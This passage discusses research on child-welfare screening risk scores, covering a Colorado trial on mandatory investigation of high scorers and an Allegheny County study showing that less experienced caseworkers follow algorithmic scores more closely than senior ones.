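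The Colorado trial offers indirect evidence on whether investigating high scorers should be mandatory. Teams that could not see the score screened out some children scoring 20 who later suffered considerable harm, so a mandatory rule might have protected them. When teams could see the score, the children they screened out at 20 did not fare much worse than average. Grimon and Mills conclude that once teams could see the score, requiring investigations of high scorers would have added little and used up review capacity. The result might differ in a county where staff pay less attention to the score or decide alone.

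Reliance on risk scores might also differ between workers in one office. In Allegheny County, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely than less experienced workers to screen in referrals when the scores and other characteristics were similar. New staff may be relying on the score too much, or senior staff too little. A single office-wide rate of agreement with the scores would hide this difference, and a stricter default could correct one group's mistakes while adding to the other's.
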